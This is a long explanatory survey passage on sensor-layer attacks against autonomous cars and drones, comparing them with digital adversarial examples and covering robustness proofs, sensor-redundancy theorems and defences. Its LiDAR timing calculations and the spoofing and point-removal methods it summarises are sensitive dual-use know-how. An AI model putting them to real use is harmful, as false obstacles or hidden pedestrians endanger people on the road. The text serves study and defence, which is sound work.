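# Attacks on the sensors of autonomous vehicles and drones, compared with digital adversarial examples

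## Three ways to falsify what a vehicle perceives

Autonomous cars and drones use cameras, laser scanners, radar, satellite receivers and motion sensors to measure their surroundings and their own movement, and software turns the measurements into steering, braking or thrust. An attacker can interfere at more than one point in this process to make the vehicle act on false information. The best-known method in machine-learning research is the digital adversarial example. The attacker alters an input, typically an image, after it is captured, usually by a small computed change, so that a neural network misinterprets it. A sensor-layer attack happens earlier, acting on the signal that a sensor receives or on the sensor's hardware to make the sensor output a false measurement. Even if the network then processes its input correctly, its output may be wrong because the measurement is false.

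The difference affects which defences work. Training a network to resist small pixel changes does little to help a satellite receiver that has locked on to a counterfeit signal, and cryptographic authentication does not help if the data were already false when they were authenticated.

### From the road to the brakes

A camera records the light that reaches it from each direction as a flat image, without distances. LiDAR measures distance by timing the echoes of its own infrared laser pulses, and each scan produces a point cloud, a set of points in three dimensions. Radar sends out radio waves of steadily changing frequency and measures both distance and speed by comparing the echo with the outgoing wave. Radar works in fog and rain but resolves less detail than a camera or LiDAR, according to *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), a survey of 48 studies of attacks on road vehicles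 (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026).

The remaining two sensors measure the vehicle's own position and motion. A receiver for global navigation satellite systems (GNSS), such as GPS and Galileo, receives signals from several satellites at once. Each signal carries the satellite's position and the time it was sent. The receiver uses the signal's delay to calculate its distance from each satellite, then combines these distances to find its location. An inertial measurement unit (IMU) contains accelerometers and gyroscopes, which measure acceleration and rate of turn. The vehicle can add up these measurements over time to estimate its position when satellite signals fail.

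A LiDAR pulse that reflects off a van 30 metres ahead returns to the sensor about 200 nanoseconds after it left. The sensor calculates distance as the speed of light times this delay, divided by two, so an error of 10 nanoseconds would shift the van's measured position by 1.5 metres. A photodiode turns the returning light into a weak electrical signal, which circuits amplify, filter and digitize before an interface passes it on. In *SoK*, a survey of weaknesses in sensor hardware, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) find ways for stray physical signals to enter at nearly all of these stages and at the power supply.

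A lidar sensor outputs points, each with three coordinates and a brightness. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) describes how Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system, processes these points. The software uses a map to discard points that lie off the road, then sorts the rest, out to 60 metres by default, into a grid of 512 by 512 cells. For each cell it computes eight features, including the number of points and the greatest height. A neural network receives these features instead of the points themselves and estimates the probability that each cell belongs to an obstacle. Further code joins the cells above a threshold of 0.5 into clusters, drops the weak clusters and draws a box around each of the others. A tracker links the boxes across successive scans and calculates speeds. Other modules predict where each object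 will go, plan a path and send commands to the brakes and steering.

An object detector is software that turns images or point clouds into labelled boxes. Most self-driving cars combine data from several sensors, which is called sensor fusion, and this can happen before or after detection. Early fusion joins raw data or low-level features before detection, for instance by projecting LiDAR points onto the camera image, and needs precise calibration between the sensors. Late fusion runs a separate detector for each sensor and then matches the results, so a LiDAR box and a camera box count as the same object if they overlap by more than a set threshold. Late fusion is more modular, but Khan and colleagues consider it vulnerable to an attacker who deceives each sensor separately.

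Cars and drones depend on different parts of this equipment. A self-driving car has to know its position to within a lane, so it checks satellite positioning or vision against a detailed map and relies heavily on fusion. A drone must first stay upright. In PX4, a widely used flight-control program, the innermost control loop runs about 400 times a second on inertial data, according to *SoK*, a survey by Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025). The typical failures therefore differ. In *SoK*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2022) describe how false inertial data can destabilise a drone and bring it down without involving an object detector, and how false positions can make a drone land by placing it inside a no-fly zone. Their standard example for a car is a non-existent obstacle that triggers hard braking on a motorway.

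### An empty road and a car that is not there

In normal operation, a sensor S measures the scene w and a model F processes the result, so the model's output is F(S(w)). For example, the road ahead may be empty while an attacker wants the model to detect a car on it.

The digital route leaves the road and the camera alone and adds a change δ to the finished image, so that the model computes F(S(w) + δ). Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *TOG*, built an attack of this type that makes detectors report objects where none exist. Training a network means holding the images fixed and adjusting the network's weights to reduce its error. The attack holds the weights fixed and adjusts the image to increase the error:

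x′ₜ₊₁ = Π[ x′ₜ + α · sign(∇L(x′ₜ)) ]

Here L is the detector's ordinary training loss measured against its original detections, α is the step size, and Π keeps every pixel within ε of its original value. With ε at 0.031 (about 8 brightness levels out of 255) and ten steps, the mean average precision of one detector on a standard set of photographs fell from 83.4% to 1.4%. This score combines how many of the real objects a detector finds with how many of its boxes are correct.

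This result is cruder than the scene needs, since the attack scattered confident false boxes over the image instead of placing one car in one lane. The attack also requires access to the data between camera and model. An intruder with that access could often replace the whole image with a photograph of a real car, so the bound on δ is mostly a convention that researchers adopt to keep the change invisible. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) pointed out early, in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, that all previous work had assumed an attacker who feeds data straight into the classifier, which is often not how a system with cameras gets its data. They showed that many adversarial images still cause errors when a camera photographs them.

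An adversarial object is a real thing or pattern that the sensor records accurately but that is designed to make a model err. The attacker changes the scene from w to w′, the sensor delivers a correct S(w′), and F misinterprets it. Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!*, used a flat, car-sized poster that resembles asphalt to make detectors report a vehicle on an empty road. They inserted it digitally into recorded street scenes, 7 to 10 metres from the vehicle carrying the cameras, 2,000 times per detector. The most susceptible of six camera-based detectors reported a vehicle within two metres of the poster's centre in 62.6% of cases, and the least susceptible in 37.3%. For the most susceptible detector, the rate was 30.4% with an ordinary picture of a car laid flat on the road in the same way, and 8.0% with a random pattern.

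The team then printed a poster and filmed it with their own camera platform, running a detector they had trained for that camera. The attack worked in 170 of 344 attempts in sunlight (49.4%), in 28.3% in shade and in 19.5% indoors. These rates do not translate directly into emergency stops, because a driving system will probably dismiss an object that appears in only one or two frames as noise, and Wang and colleagues did not use the detector to drive a vehicle. The camera accurately recorded a poster that was on the road. A LiDAR pointed at the same spot would have measured a flat surface, which is why a second kind of sensor looks especially promising against this attack.

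In a sensor-layer attack, the attacker sends a signal a to the sensor, which then outputs S(w, a) instead of S(w). The road stays empty, and nobody alters the data after capture. For LiDAR, the signal is laser light. If the attacker's pulse reaches the photodiode while the sensor is waiting for an echo, the circuits time it as an echo and report a point where there is only air. If there are enough of these points, arranged as a real car would produce them, "car" is the correct reading of the scan. A better detector would report the car with greater confidence, and no test on that scan alone could distinguish the empty road from one with a real car on it.

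Real attackers have far less control than that. When Cao and colleagues reproduced an existing laser attack, their false points covered a strip only 8 degrees wide, and Apollo's detector did not identify any of the shapes they tried, including a wall, as an obstacle.

### Spoofing, jamming and relaying

Spoofing feeds a sensor a false signal that it accepts as genuine, while jamming drowns out the genuine signal so that the sensor measures nothing useful. Xu and colleagues left jamming out of their survey because it blocks data crudely, gives the attacker little control over what the vehicle does next, and is generally easy to detect. But a vehicle that detects it has lost its position must still respond, and a drone in flight has fewer options than a car, which can pull over.

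In a relay attack, the attacker re-sends a genuine signal late or from another place, so only its timing is false. A LiDAR pulse that comes back late makes an object seem farther away, so the first published LiDAR relay could create points only beyond the attacker's own position. Cao and colleagues recount that later work by others also produced points closer to the sensor than the attacker, by exploiting the regular timing of the sensor's pulses.

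A false signal can also reach a sensor through a channel it was never meant to respond to. Sound at the right pitch makes the tiny vibrating parts of a gyroscope resonate, and the circuits register a false rotation. Wires inside a device can pick up radio waves like an antenna. *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Giechaskiel and Rasmussen, 2020) calls these attacks "out-of-band" and defines them by a mismatch between the true physical property and its digitised version. Holding a flame to a thermometer does not count, because the reading matches the thermometer's actual temperature.

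Their survey also gives the most general argument for treating sensors as a separate problem. Cryptography can protect the digital link between a sensor and a computer, but it can't authenticate the physical quantity that the sensor turns into a voltage, such as the pressure of a gust of wind. The argument is weaker for signals that are transmitted deliberately. A satellite operator can sign its messages, and a LiDAR can give its pulses a random pattern and ignore echoes that lack it. However, an attacker can still relay a signed satellite message, which will pass the signature check because it is genuine.

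### The three attacks side by side

| | Digital adversarial example | Adversarial object | Sensor-layer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is false | The data, after capture | Nothing in the measurement; the scene contains a misleading object | The measurement itself |
| What the attacker must reach | The data between sensor and model | A place within the sensor's view | The sensor, by light, radio, sound or electromagnetic fields, or its hardware |
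| What limits the attacker | A bound on the change to each pixel, usually set by the researcher | Printing, lighting, viewing angle, distance | Physics of the sensor, aim, timing, range |
| Does the model err about its input? | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Where a defence can act | The data link; the model | The model; comparison with another kind of sensor or with earlier frames | The sensor; comparison with other sensors or with earlier data; the model, if the false data are imperfect |

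Not everyone divides the attacks this way. Xiao and colleagues exclude adversarial objects from their survey because these exploit no flaw in the sensor, while Zhang and colleagues list printed patches alongside laser spoofing because both can end in a collision. The second approach has merits for someone designing a vehicle, but where the false information enters is a better guide to what a given defence could achieve. For example, *GhostImage* (2020) describes an attack on the camera that modifies no object in the scene, and notes that most defences against adversarial examples do not apply to it because they assume a bounded perturbation.

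Some attacks fit two categories. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes a sticker placed on the camera itself, which makes it an attack on the sensor's hardware, but the sticker's pattern was optimised against an image classifier. The classifier's accuracy dropped to 27%, and on average 52% of attempts produced the wrong label that the attacker had chosen. After their laser attack failed, Cao and colleagues similarly computed where a limited number of false points would mislead the detector most, which raised the success rate to around 75%. Zhang and colleagues cite another combination, in which a printed patch has no effect until sound disturbs the camera's stabiliser.

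In these hybrids, the sensor's output is false and the model also misclassifies it, since a person looking at the same few points would not call them a car. A more robust model can therefore help against a hybrid, but not against a false measurement that closely copies a true one, because the model then makes no error to correct. As attackers' hardware improves, they need the optimisation less, and defences at the model can contribute less.

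### What different kinds of evidence can show

A mathematical proof covers every attacker and algorithm that meets its assumptions. To find out whether a particular sensor meets them, researchers aim a signal at a real device in a laboratory and record its output. These tests show that a certain signal can falsify the device's output at a certain distance, usually when the target is stationary and the attacker is able to adjust the aim.

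Tests on recorded datasets or in simulators can cover thousands of scenes. The road poster, for example, was tested in 2,000 placements per detector. But researchers insert the false points or pixels into the data themselves, so the results hold for real attacks only if real equipment could produce the same points or pixels. Zhang and colleagues consider this unclear for several attacks that use optimised point clouds. They also found that of 59 attacks on object detection or localisation, only 4 had been tested on a system that fuses several sensors. The success rates for the other 55 each describe a single component, and a camera may still detect an object that an attacker has erased from the LiDAR scan.

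Trials on moving vehicles reintroduce vibration, distance and changing angles. The most informative are closed-loop trials, in which the attacked system's outputs steer the vehicle and researchers can see the physical result. These trials tend to involve one vehicle and few runs. Only field observation can show that people other than researchers carry out these attacks, and how often. As of 2020, Giechaskiel and Rasmussen knew of no out-of-band attack openly conducted outside a laboratory.

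## What can be proved about false measurements

Researchers have proved many guarantees about how a model behaves when someone alters its input slightly. These guarantees do not cover false measurements, and a short argument shows that no better model could extend them that far. Other theorems, mostly from control engineering, give the number of sensors a vehicle needs when an attacker falsifies some of them. Both sets of results are mathematically exact, but it is an open question whether a real car or drone meets their assumptions.

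### Guarantees for small changes

Adversarial training hardens a neural network by training it on attacked inputs. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a contest between attacker and defender:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in 𝒮 of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an input, y its correct label, θ the network's weights, L the loss and 𝒮 the set of changes the attacker can make. E is the average over the data. The inner maximisation is a step-by-step attack like the one in *TOG*. The outer minimisation is ordinary training, except that the network learns from the worst version of each input. If the loss is small for every change in 𝒮, no change in 𝒮 fools the network.

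Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network. Mądry and colleagues restarted their attack from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images and kept reaching similar losses. This is good evidence, though not proof, that no attack of the same type would have been much stronger. Their best network for small colour photographs classified 46% of them correctly under the strongest attack they tried.

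Randomized smoothing does come with a proof. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, take any classifier f, run it on many copies of the input with random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every pixel, and answer with the most frequent class. Suppose f returns class A on at least a fraction p_A of the noisy copies, and every other class on at most a fraction p_B. Then the smoothed classifier returns A for every altered input x + δ with ‖δ‖₂ < R, where

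R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

‖δ‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve.

Moving the input by δ moves the whole distribution of noisy copies by δ. The proof relies on the overlap between the old and new distributions, which is large when δ is small compared with σ and limits how far the share of copies that f assigns to A can fall. With two classes, the worst possible f has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, and the share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ). Class A keeps its majority as long as ‖δ‖₂ is below σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

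With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the two inverse values are 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 0.125 × 2.56 ≈ 0.32. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.32 covers a change of about 82 levels out of 255 to one pixel, or about 8 levels to each of 100 pixels. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the formula can't be improved without knowing more about f. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, they certified a correct answer for 49% of images at a radius of 0.5 and for 12% at a radius of 3.

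A false car is far outside this range. If an attacker adds one to a greyscale image by changing 10,000 pixels by 50 levels each, ‖δ‖₂ is about 19.6, or 60 times the radius in the example. But a larger radius would not solve the problem, because both methods assume that the correct label stays the same when the input changes. In Mądry and colleagues' formula, y does not depend on δ, and they choose 𝒮 to contain images that look alike to people. This is reasonable for a digital adversarial example, since a photograph of an empty road with an invisible change is still a photograph of an empty road. But a well-forged LiDAR scan of a car is the same as the scan a real car would produce, so its correct label is "car", as it would be in any training set.

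Widening 𝒮 to include such scans does not help, because the network would then have to learn the labels "car" and "empty" for the same scan, and no choice of weights gives a low loss on both. Smoothing fails for a different reason. If nearly all noisy copies of the forged scan look like a car, p_A for "car" is high, and the method issues a valid certificate for "car" with a large radius even though the road is empty.

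### Two roads, one measurement

Let w₀ be an empty road and w₁ the same road with a car on it. The attacker sends a signal a towards the sensor on the empty road, and nobody interferes on the occupied one. The forgery is perfect if both situations produce the same measurement x:

S(w₀, a) = S(w₁, 0) = x

Any procedure D that receives x and answers "car" or "empty" gives the same answer whether the road is occupied or empty, because x is the same in both situations. Its answer is therefore wrong in one of them. This is true of every algorithm, including any neural network, however large or well trained.

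Randomizing D's answers does not help either. If D answers "car" with probability r, it errs with probability r on the empty road and 1 − r on the occupied one. The two error rates add up to 1, so at least one is 50% or more.

Real sensors are noisy, so each road produces a range of possible measurements. Let d be the largest difference between any event's probabilities on the two roads, so that d is 0 when the measurements are statistically identical and 1 when a perfect test exists. The probability that D answers "car" then differs between the roads by at most d, so the two error rates add up to at least 1 − d. If a forgery has a slight flaw, say d = 0.2, the error rates still add up to at least 80%. To detect forgeries reliably, the defender needs flaws that appear in nearly every forged scan, or enough independent scans to combine the evidence from small flaws.

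In *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors*, Shoukry, Martin and colleagues (2016) similarly concluded from the hardware side that no later processing can repair the data once a sensor has digitised a manipulated signal. This is right for processing that uses only that sensor's data, but too strong as a general statement. Their own example, comparing a GPS position with the distance recorded by an odometer, is a kind of processing after digitisation.

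### Why a system should usually believe a perfect forgery

A vehicle whose software can't tell the two roads apart must still either brake or continue. The better choice depends on how often each situation occurs. Suppose that a real stopped car blocks 1 in every 1,000 stretches of road, that an attacker forges one on 1 in every 1,000,000, and that the sensor makes no other errors. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the car is real is

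P(real | x) ≈ 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.000001) ≈ 0.999

These frequencies are invented, but the conclusion holds whenever real obstacles are much more common than forged ones. Ignoring such scans would lead to a collision with a real car 999 times out of 1,000, so it would make sense only if a needless emergency stop did about 1,000 times as much harm as a collision. The right decision is therefore to brake, even though the attacker relies on that response.

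The same calculation shows how much contrary evidence it would take to change the decision. For example, if a radar misses 1% of real cars and reports a car on 1% of empty roads, a report of no car lowers the odds in favour of a real car from 1,000 to 1 to about 10 to 1. The car is still probably real, because an ordinary radar failure is more common than a laser attack. If a second sensor with the same error rates also reports nothing, and the two fail independently, the odds become about 10 to 1 in favour of an attack. Even then, braking may be the safer choice, given the harm a collision could do.

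Attackers choose where and when to strike, so the base rate of attacks varies with place and time. A warning of attacks on other cars at the same junction could change the estimated probability of an attack more than an additional sensor would.

### What the argument leaves open

Therefore, no method that processes only x can be right about both roads. This argument does not cover imperfect forgeries or systems that have information from outside x.

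How good a forged measurement is has to be determined by experiment. *A Framework for Evaluating Security in the Presence of Signal Injection Attacks* (Giechaskiel, Zhang and Rasmussen, 2019) grades attacks by how much control the attacker has over the sensor's output. In an existential injection, the attacker only disturbs the reading. In a selective injection, the attacker accurately produces a chosen waveform, and in a universal injection, the attacker can accurately produce any waveform. The model limits the attacker's peak voltage and includes distortion of the incoming signal by the victim's wiring and converter. According to the paper, these electrical properties generally prevent attackers from setting a reading arbitrarily and precisely.

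To forge a car perfectly, an attacker would at least have to selectively inject exactly the signal that a real car causes. Cao and colleagues' strip of points, 8 degrees wide, fell far short of that, which gave a defender something to look for. Attackers do not always need such precision, though. A vehicle adds up its gyroscope's readings to obtain a heading, so a false rotation of 0.1 degrees per second, which could pass as noise in each reading, becomes an error of 6 degrees after a minute.

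### Signatures and the relay attack

One kind of outside information is proof of where a signal came from. A satellite can sign its message with a secret key, and a receiver can check the signature with the matching public key. An attacker without the secret key can't invent a message that passes the check.

Signed satellite messages stop an attacker from making up data but not from delaying it. A relayed message still passes the signature check, because the attacker has changed only its arrival time. A delay of 100 nanoseconds makes the satellite seem 30 metres farther away. The satellite cannot sign the arrival time, because that depends on where the receiver is. A very accurate independent clock in the vehicle would expose the delay, but receivers normally set their clocks by the same satellites.

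LiDAR and radar are in a better position because they emit the signal themselves and record when it left. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen describe relay attacks on such sensors as a race between the attacker's signal and the true echo. An attacker who has to receive a pulse before copying it loses that race for any point closer than the attacker, and so cannot fake an object there. Pulse fingerprinting enforces this limit by making the next pulse unpredictable. But the limit does not stop an attacker at the roadside 10 metres ahead from placing a false car at 30 metres.

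### Testing the sensor with silence

Shoukry and colleagues' own defence, PyCRA, uses the sensor's control over its emissions in another way. The sensor multiplies its normal outgoing signal A(t) by a secret random switch u(t), which is either 1 or 0:

B(t) = u(t) · A(t)

When u(t) is 0, the sensor emits nothing. Ordinary objects only reflect, so they should return nothing, and any signal that arrives during the silence comes from an attacker. An attacker who notices the silence can stop transmitting, but no transmitter stops instantly, so the sensor can pick up the leftover signal.

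Because the sensor's own signal also takes time to die away, PyCRA calculates the output ŷ(t) expected as the signal fades and compares it with the actual output y(t). It raises an alarm when the average of (y − ŷ)² over a short window exceeds a threshold. In one example, the attacker's equipment was 15 times as fast as the sensor's and fell silent within 2 milliseconds, and PyCRA still detected the attack. Shoukry and colleagues also propose a "confusion phase", in which the sensor lowers its signal relative to the background noise so that the attacker takes longer to notice the silence.

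The experiments used magnetic encoders, like those that measure wheel speed in cars, and readers for radio identification tags. Shoukry and colleagues expect the method to work for optical sensors and radar too, but did not test it on them. The sensor has to take a measurement before the attacker's signal has died away, and a LiDAR works on a scale of nanoseconds. An attacker who only answers pulses stops transmitting whenever the sensor does, except for the brief time the last signal takes to die away.

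PyCRA also assumes that the measured object is trustworthy, so it does not protect against an adversarial object such as Wang and colleagues' road poster. It does not apply to passive sensors, such as ordinary cameras, satellite receivers and accelerometers, because they have no outgoing signal to switch off.

### Comparing a measurement with earlier ones

Vehicles move in predictable ways. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that scans the road ten times a second should find a stationary obstacle 2 metres closer in each scan. If an obstacle appears at 30 metres and the previous scans showed nothing at 32 or 34, the measurement is suspect, although a real car may have pulled out of a side road.

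Xiao and colleagues point out that feedback control makes such checks easier. The measurements depend largely on the vehicle's own previous actions, so the software can predict them and trigger an alarm or a fail-safe response when the actual measurements differ too much from the predictions. Feedback also makes a successful attack worse, because the controller corrects an error that does not exist. For example, a camera stabiliser that receives false motion data can shake the camera.

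A well-prepared attacker can make the false car appear at 80 metres and bring it 2 metres closer with every scan. The argument about the two roads then applies again, with x standing for the whole series of scans rather than one scan. Motion checks make the attack much harder in practice, because the attacker must keep the forgery consistent over time against a moving target, but no theorem rules it out.

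### How many sensors are enough

Suppose p sensors measure the same distance without noise, and an attacker can set up to q of the readings to any value. The defender does not know which readings the attacker controls.

If an attacker can corrupt up to q sensors, the defender needs at least q + 1 to detect an attack. With only q, the attacker can set every reading to the same false value, which the defender cannot distinguish from a true measurement. With q + 1, at least one reading is true, so the readings all agree only if they are all true.

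If an attacker can falsify q sensors, the defender needs at least 2q + 1 sensors to find the correct distance. With only 2q, the attacker can make q of them show 12 metres while the other q correctly show 30. The readings would be the same if the true distance were 12 metres and the attacker had falsified the other q. With 2q + 1, at least q + 1 sensors show the true value and at most q show any other, so a majority vote is correct.

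If two sensors measure the same distance as 30 and 12 metres, at least one reading is false, but there is no way to determine which from the readings alone, or whether the vehicle has room to stop. If a third sensor reads 30 metres and at most one sensor is false, the distance is 30 metres. But if an attacker controls two of the three sensors and makes both read 12 metres, a majority vote returns the false distance. Three sensors are enough to detect that up to two readings are false, or to correct one false reading, but a system that always follows the majority will miss two false readings that agree.

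Even when there are enough sensors, noise lets an attacker falsify readings slightly without being detected. Lee, Shim and Eun (2018) calculated by how much in *On Redundant Observability*. In the simple case where p sensors all measure the same distance, each with an error of at most v, the defender averages the readings. A reading that differs from the average by more than √p · v proves that at least one reading is false. If no reading differs by that much, and at least one sensor is intact, the attacker has shifted no reading by more than 2(√p + 1) · v, and the average is wrong by at most (√p + 1) · v. For three sensors accurate to 10 centimetres, these limits are about 55 and 27 centimetres. Errors of that size are far too small to turn 30 metres into 12, but they could matter for keeping to a lane.

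Interval fusion, which the computer scientist Keith Marzullo developed, is an alternative to averaging. Each sensor supplies a range that contains the true value if the sensor is intact. If at most q of p sensors are false, the true value lies in at least p − q of the ranges, so the method returns the span from the lowest to the highest point that lies in that many ranges. For the ranges 29.5 to 30.5, 29.9 to 30.9 and 11.5 to 12.5 metres, with q = 1, the result is 29.9 to 30.5. An attacker who moves the false third range to 30.4 to 31.4 stretches the result to 29.9 to 30.9, which still contains the true value but is less precise.

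### Sensors that measure different things over time

Real vehicles rarely have several sensors for exactly the same quantity. They measure position, speed and rotation, and physics connects these over time. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, extended the counting rule to this case with a linear model:

x(t+1) = A x(t),  y(t) = C x(t) + e(t)

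The state x might consist of position and speed. The matrix A describes how the state changes from one time step to the next, C describes how each sensor's reading depends on the state, and e is what the attacker adds to the readings. The attacker controls at most q sensors, and these stay the same throughout.

Fawzi and colleagues proved that a method for recovering the state exists if and only if any two different states would lead to different readings in more than 2q sensors at some point during the observation. Their proof is a version of the argument about the two roads. Suppose two states lead to different readings in only 2q sensors. If half of these sensors show the readings for the first state and half show those for the second, either state could be the true one, with the attacker controlling the half that contradicts it. When all p sensors measure the same distance, the condition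 reduces to p > 2q, the same rule as before.

*Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (Shoukry and Tabuada, 2013) puts the condition in a form that is easier to check. Engineers call a system observable if its readings over time determine its state. Recovery is possible exactly when the system stays observable after the removal of any 2q sensors, so it is never possible when half or more of the sensors are false. Lee and colleagues' corresponding condition for noticing an attack is that the system stays observable after the removal of any q sensors. *A Satisfiability Modulo Theory Approach to Secure State Reconstruction* (2015) extends the definition to nonlinear systems, which matters for vehicles that turn.

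A car on a straight road might have a satellite receiver, a LiDAR that finds its position by matching the surroundings to a map, and a wheel sensor that measures speed. If an attacker can falsify any one of them, the three sensors are not enough to recover the car's position. Two states with the same speed and positions 5 metres apart give the same wheel sensor reading, so only two sensors differ, and the condition requires more than two. If the satellite receiver and the LiDAR disagree by a constant 5 metres, nothing in the data shows which is right. The car can still recover its speed, because position sensors reveal speed over time, so two states with different speeds produce different readings in all three sensors. To recover its position as well, the car would need a third way of measuring it.

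Fawzi and colleagues also proved that "almost all" linear systems can correct the maximum number of false sensors, which is the largest whole number below p/2. "Almost all" means that a system with randomly chosen matrix entries has this property with probability 1. But a wheel sensor's response to position is exactly zero, and structural zeros like this make the car in the example an exception, so an engineer has to check the actual set of sensors. The number of subsets to check doubles with each additional sensor, but is only 1,024 for a car with ten sensors.

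### Do real vehicles meet the assumptions?

The counting rules assume that intact sensors agree within a known error. A camera and a LiDAR measure different things, so software must first convert their data into comparable statements, such as "car at 30 metres", and it makes mistakes. The sensors can also disagree when nobody has falsified a measurement, as they would about a poster of a car on the road. Designers can widen the tolerance to avoid false alarms, but in Lee and colleagues' formula the room for a hidden attack grows in proportion to the tolerance.

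It is harder to know q, the number of false sensors in the theorems, because an attacker's effort depends on how many separate attacks are necessary. Xiao and colleagues consider redundant sensors ineffective against interference through the power supply, because it can reach all of them. Mixing different models of motion sensor helps more against sound, since they usually resonate at different frequencies and a single tone is therefore less effective. An attack that fools two modalities at once counts as q = 2, even if it takes only one device or object. Similarly, an attacker with a laser may be able to treat three cameras of the same model facing the same way as a single target, even if a specification counts them as three sensors.

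Many fusion systems weight each sensor by its estimated uncertainty instead of taking a vote. Xiao and colleagues describe one that combined satellite positioning, LiDAR and inertial data. When the LiDAR and inertial estimates were both uncertain, the fused position depended mainly on the satellite signals, so false signals could take it over.

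## Laboratory measurements on LiDAR and radar

In the argument about the two roads, the attacker could send exactly the right signal. To do this to a LiDAR, an attacker has to time laser pulses to within a few nanoseconds. Laboratory tests have shown this is possible against one widely used older model. It is much harder to fake a car on newer models, but most of those tested are still easy to blind.

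### What a nanosecond is worth

A pulsed LiDAR converts the time t between a pulse and its echo into a distance,

d = ct/2

where c is the speed of light, so each nanosecond of delay adds 15 centimetres. After each shot, the receiver stays open long enough to catch an echo from the sensor's maximum range, which takes about 1.3 microseconds for 200 metres. Any light of a suitable wavelength that arrives in this window counts as an echo, whatever its source.

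When several pulses arrive in one measurement window, the LiDAR normally reports the strongest. This favours an attacker, because the attacker's beam is aimed straight at the sensor, while a genuine echo is light that an object has scattered in all directions.

Timing is harder for the attacker. Suppose the attacker stands at distance D and replies to each pulse after a delay τ. The pulse takes D/c to reach the attacker and the reply takes just as long to come back, so the LiDAR calculates

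d = c(2D/c + τ)/2 = D + cτ/2

Since the delay τ can't be negative, the false point is never nearer than the attacker. If the attacker is 20 metres away, the earliest possible reply arrives 133 nanoseconds after the LiDAR fires, which puts the false point at 20 metres. For a false point at 8 metres, the attacker's light would have to arrive 53.3 nanoseconds after the LiDAR fires. That light takes 66.7 nanoseconds to reach the sensor, so it would have to leave 13.4 nanoseconds before the LiDAR fires.

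To produce a nearer point, the attacker therefore has to predict the LiDAR's pulses. Many older LiDARs fire at regular intervals and sweep the scene in a fixed pattern, so an attacker who detects one pulse can calculate when and in which directions the next ones will leave. Prediction also removes a second limit of the relay attack. A scanning LiDAR's beam reaches the attacker only when it points that way, so a simple reply always produces a point in the attacker's own direction. By predicting the pulses, the attacker can send light while the LiDAR is scanning somewhere else.

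Random timing takes the prediction away, so each false point lands too near or too far by an amount that the attacker can't control.

### A whole car made of false points

In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) aimed a laser device at nine commercial LiDARs. Three were first-generation models from 2016 and 2017, and six came out between 2019 and 2021. Nearly all earlier injection experiments had used a single model, the Velodyne VLP-16, a spinning sensor with 16 vertically stacked lasers.

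Against the VLP-16, at distances of 2 to 10 metres, the team injected between 6,131 and 7,950 false points across more than 80 degrees. The strip of false points in the 2019 experiment that failed to fool Apollo's detector was 8 degrees wide. A real car close ahead produces about 2,000 points over 15 degrees, so the new device had more than enough capacity to imitate a whole car. The team also drew letters, a person and a car in the point cloud, which demonstrated the control over shape that earlier studies had only assumed.

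Individual points in the shapes were off by about 10 centimetres in depth, which corresponds to a timing error of 0.7 nanoseconds, and the whole figure jumped back and forth by about 35 centimetres between scans. At ten scans a second, these jumps look like sudden changes in speed of several metres per second, which a motion check could detect. Within a single scan, though, the false points have roughly the shape that a real car would produce, so the attacker no longer has to search for arrangements of points that happen to confuse the detector.

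Sato and colleagues counted injected points on seven of the nine LiDARs, but only on the VLP-16 could they choose the shape the points formed. Its successor, the VLP-32c, fires two lasers at once. The attacker's beam is wider than the sensor and reaches both receivers, so false points always came in pairs at the same distance. The five newer models either randomise their timing or mark their pulses, so the team could only fire at them blindly and count the false points that appeared.

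### Making a real object disappear

An attacker can also delete points. Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2022), in *You Can't See Me*, did this by combining two ordinary features of LiDAR systems. The sensor gives priority to the strongest pulse, and the sensor or the driving software discards very close points because the pulse's short return time is hard to measure accurately. For the VLP-16, the manufacturer recommends a minimum distance of 1 metre, and Apollo discards everything within 90 centimetres.

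In a physical removal attack, the attacker sends strong pulses timed to look like echoes from just in front of the sensor. The LiDAR drops the true echo from a pedestrian because it is weaker, and a filter then drops the false one because it is too near, leaving no point in that direction. The attacker has to predict when the LiDAR will fire, because the false points must be nearer to the sensor than the attacker is. The timing can be less precise than for creating a false car, since any distance under the filter's threshold works. A threshold of 90 centimetres gives a timing margin of 6 nanoseconds.

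Cao and colleagues could clear a 45-degree sector of a VLP-16 LiDAR's view, and they hid pedestrians from it outdoors with the attack device up to 10 metres away. Sato and colleagues later widened the sector to 85 degrees with improved equipment. The empty sector can reveal the attack, since the road and nearby buildings normally reflect the laser. Cao and colleagues proposed two detection methods. In tests on synthetic and recorded attacks, the better one caught every attack and raised a false alarm on 0.02% of the clean data, but detecting an attack does not restore the missing pedestrian to the data.

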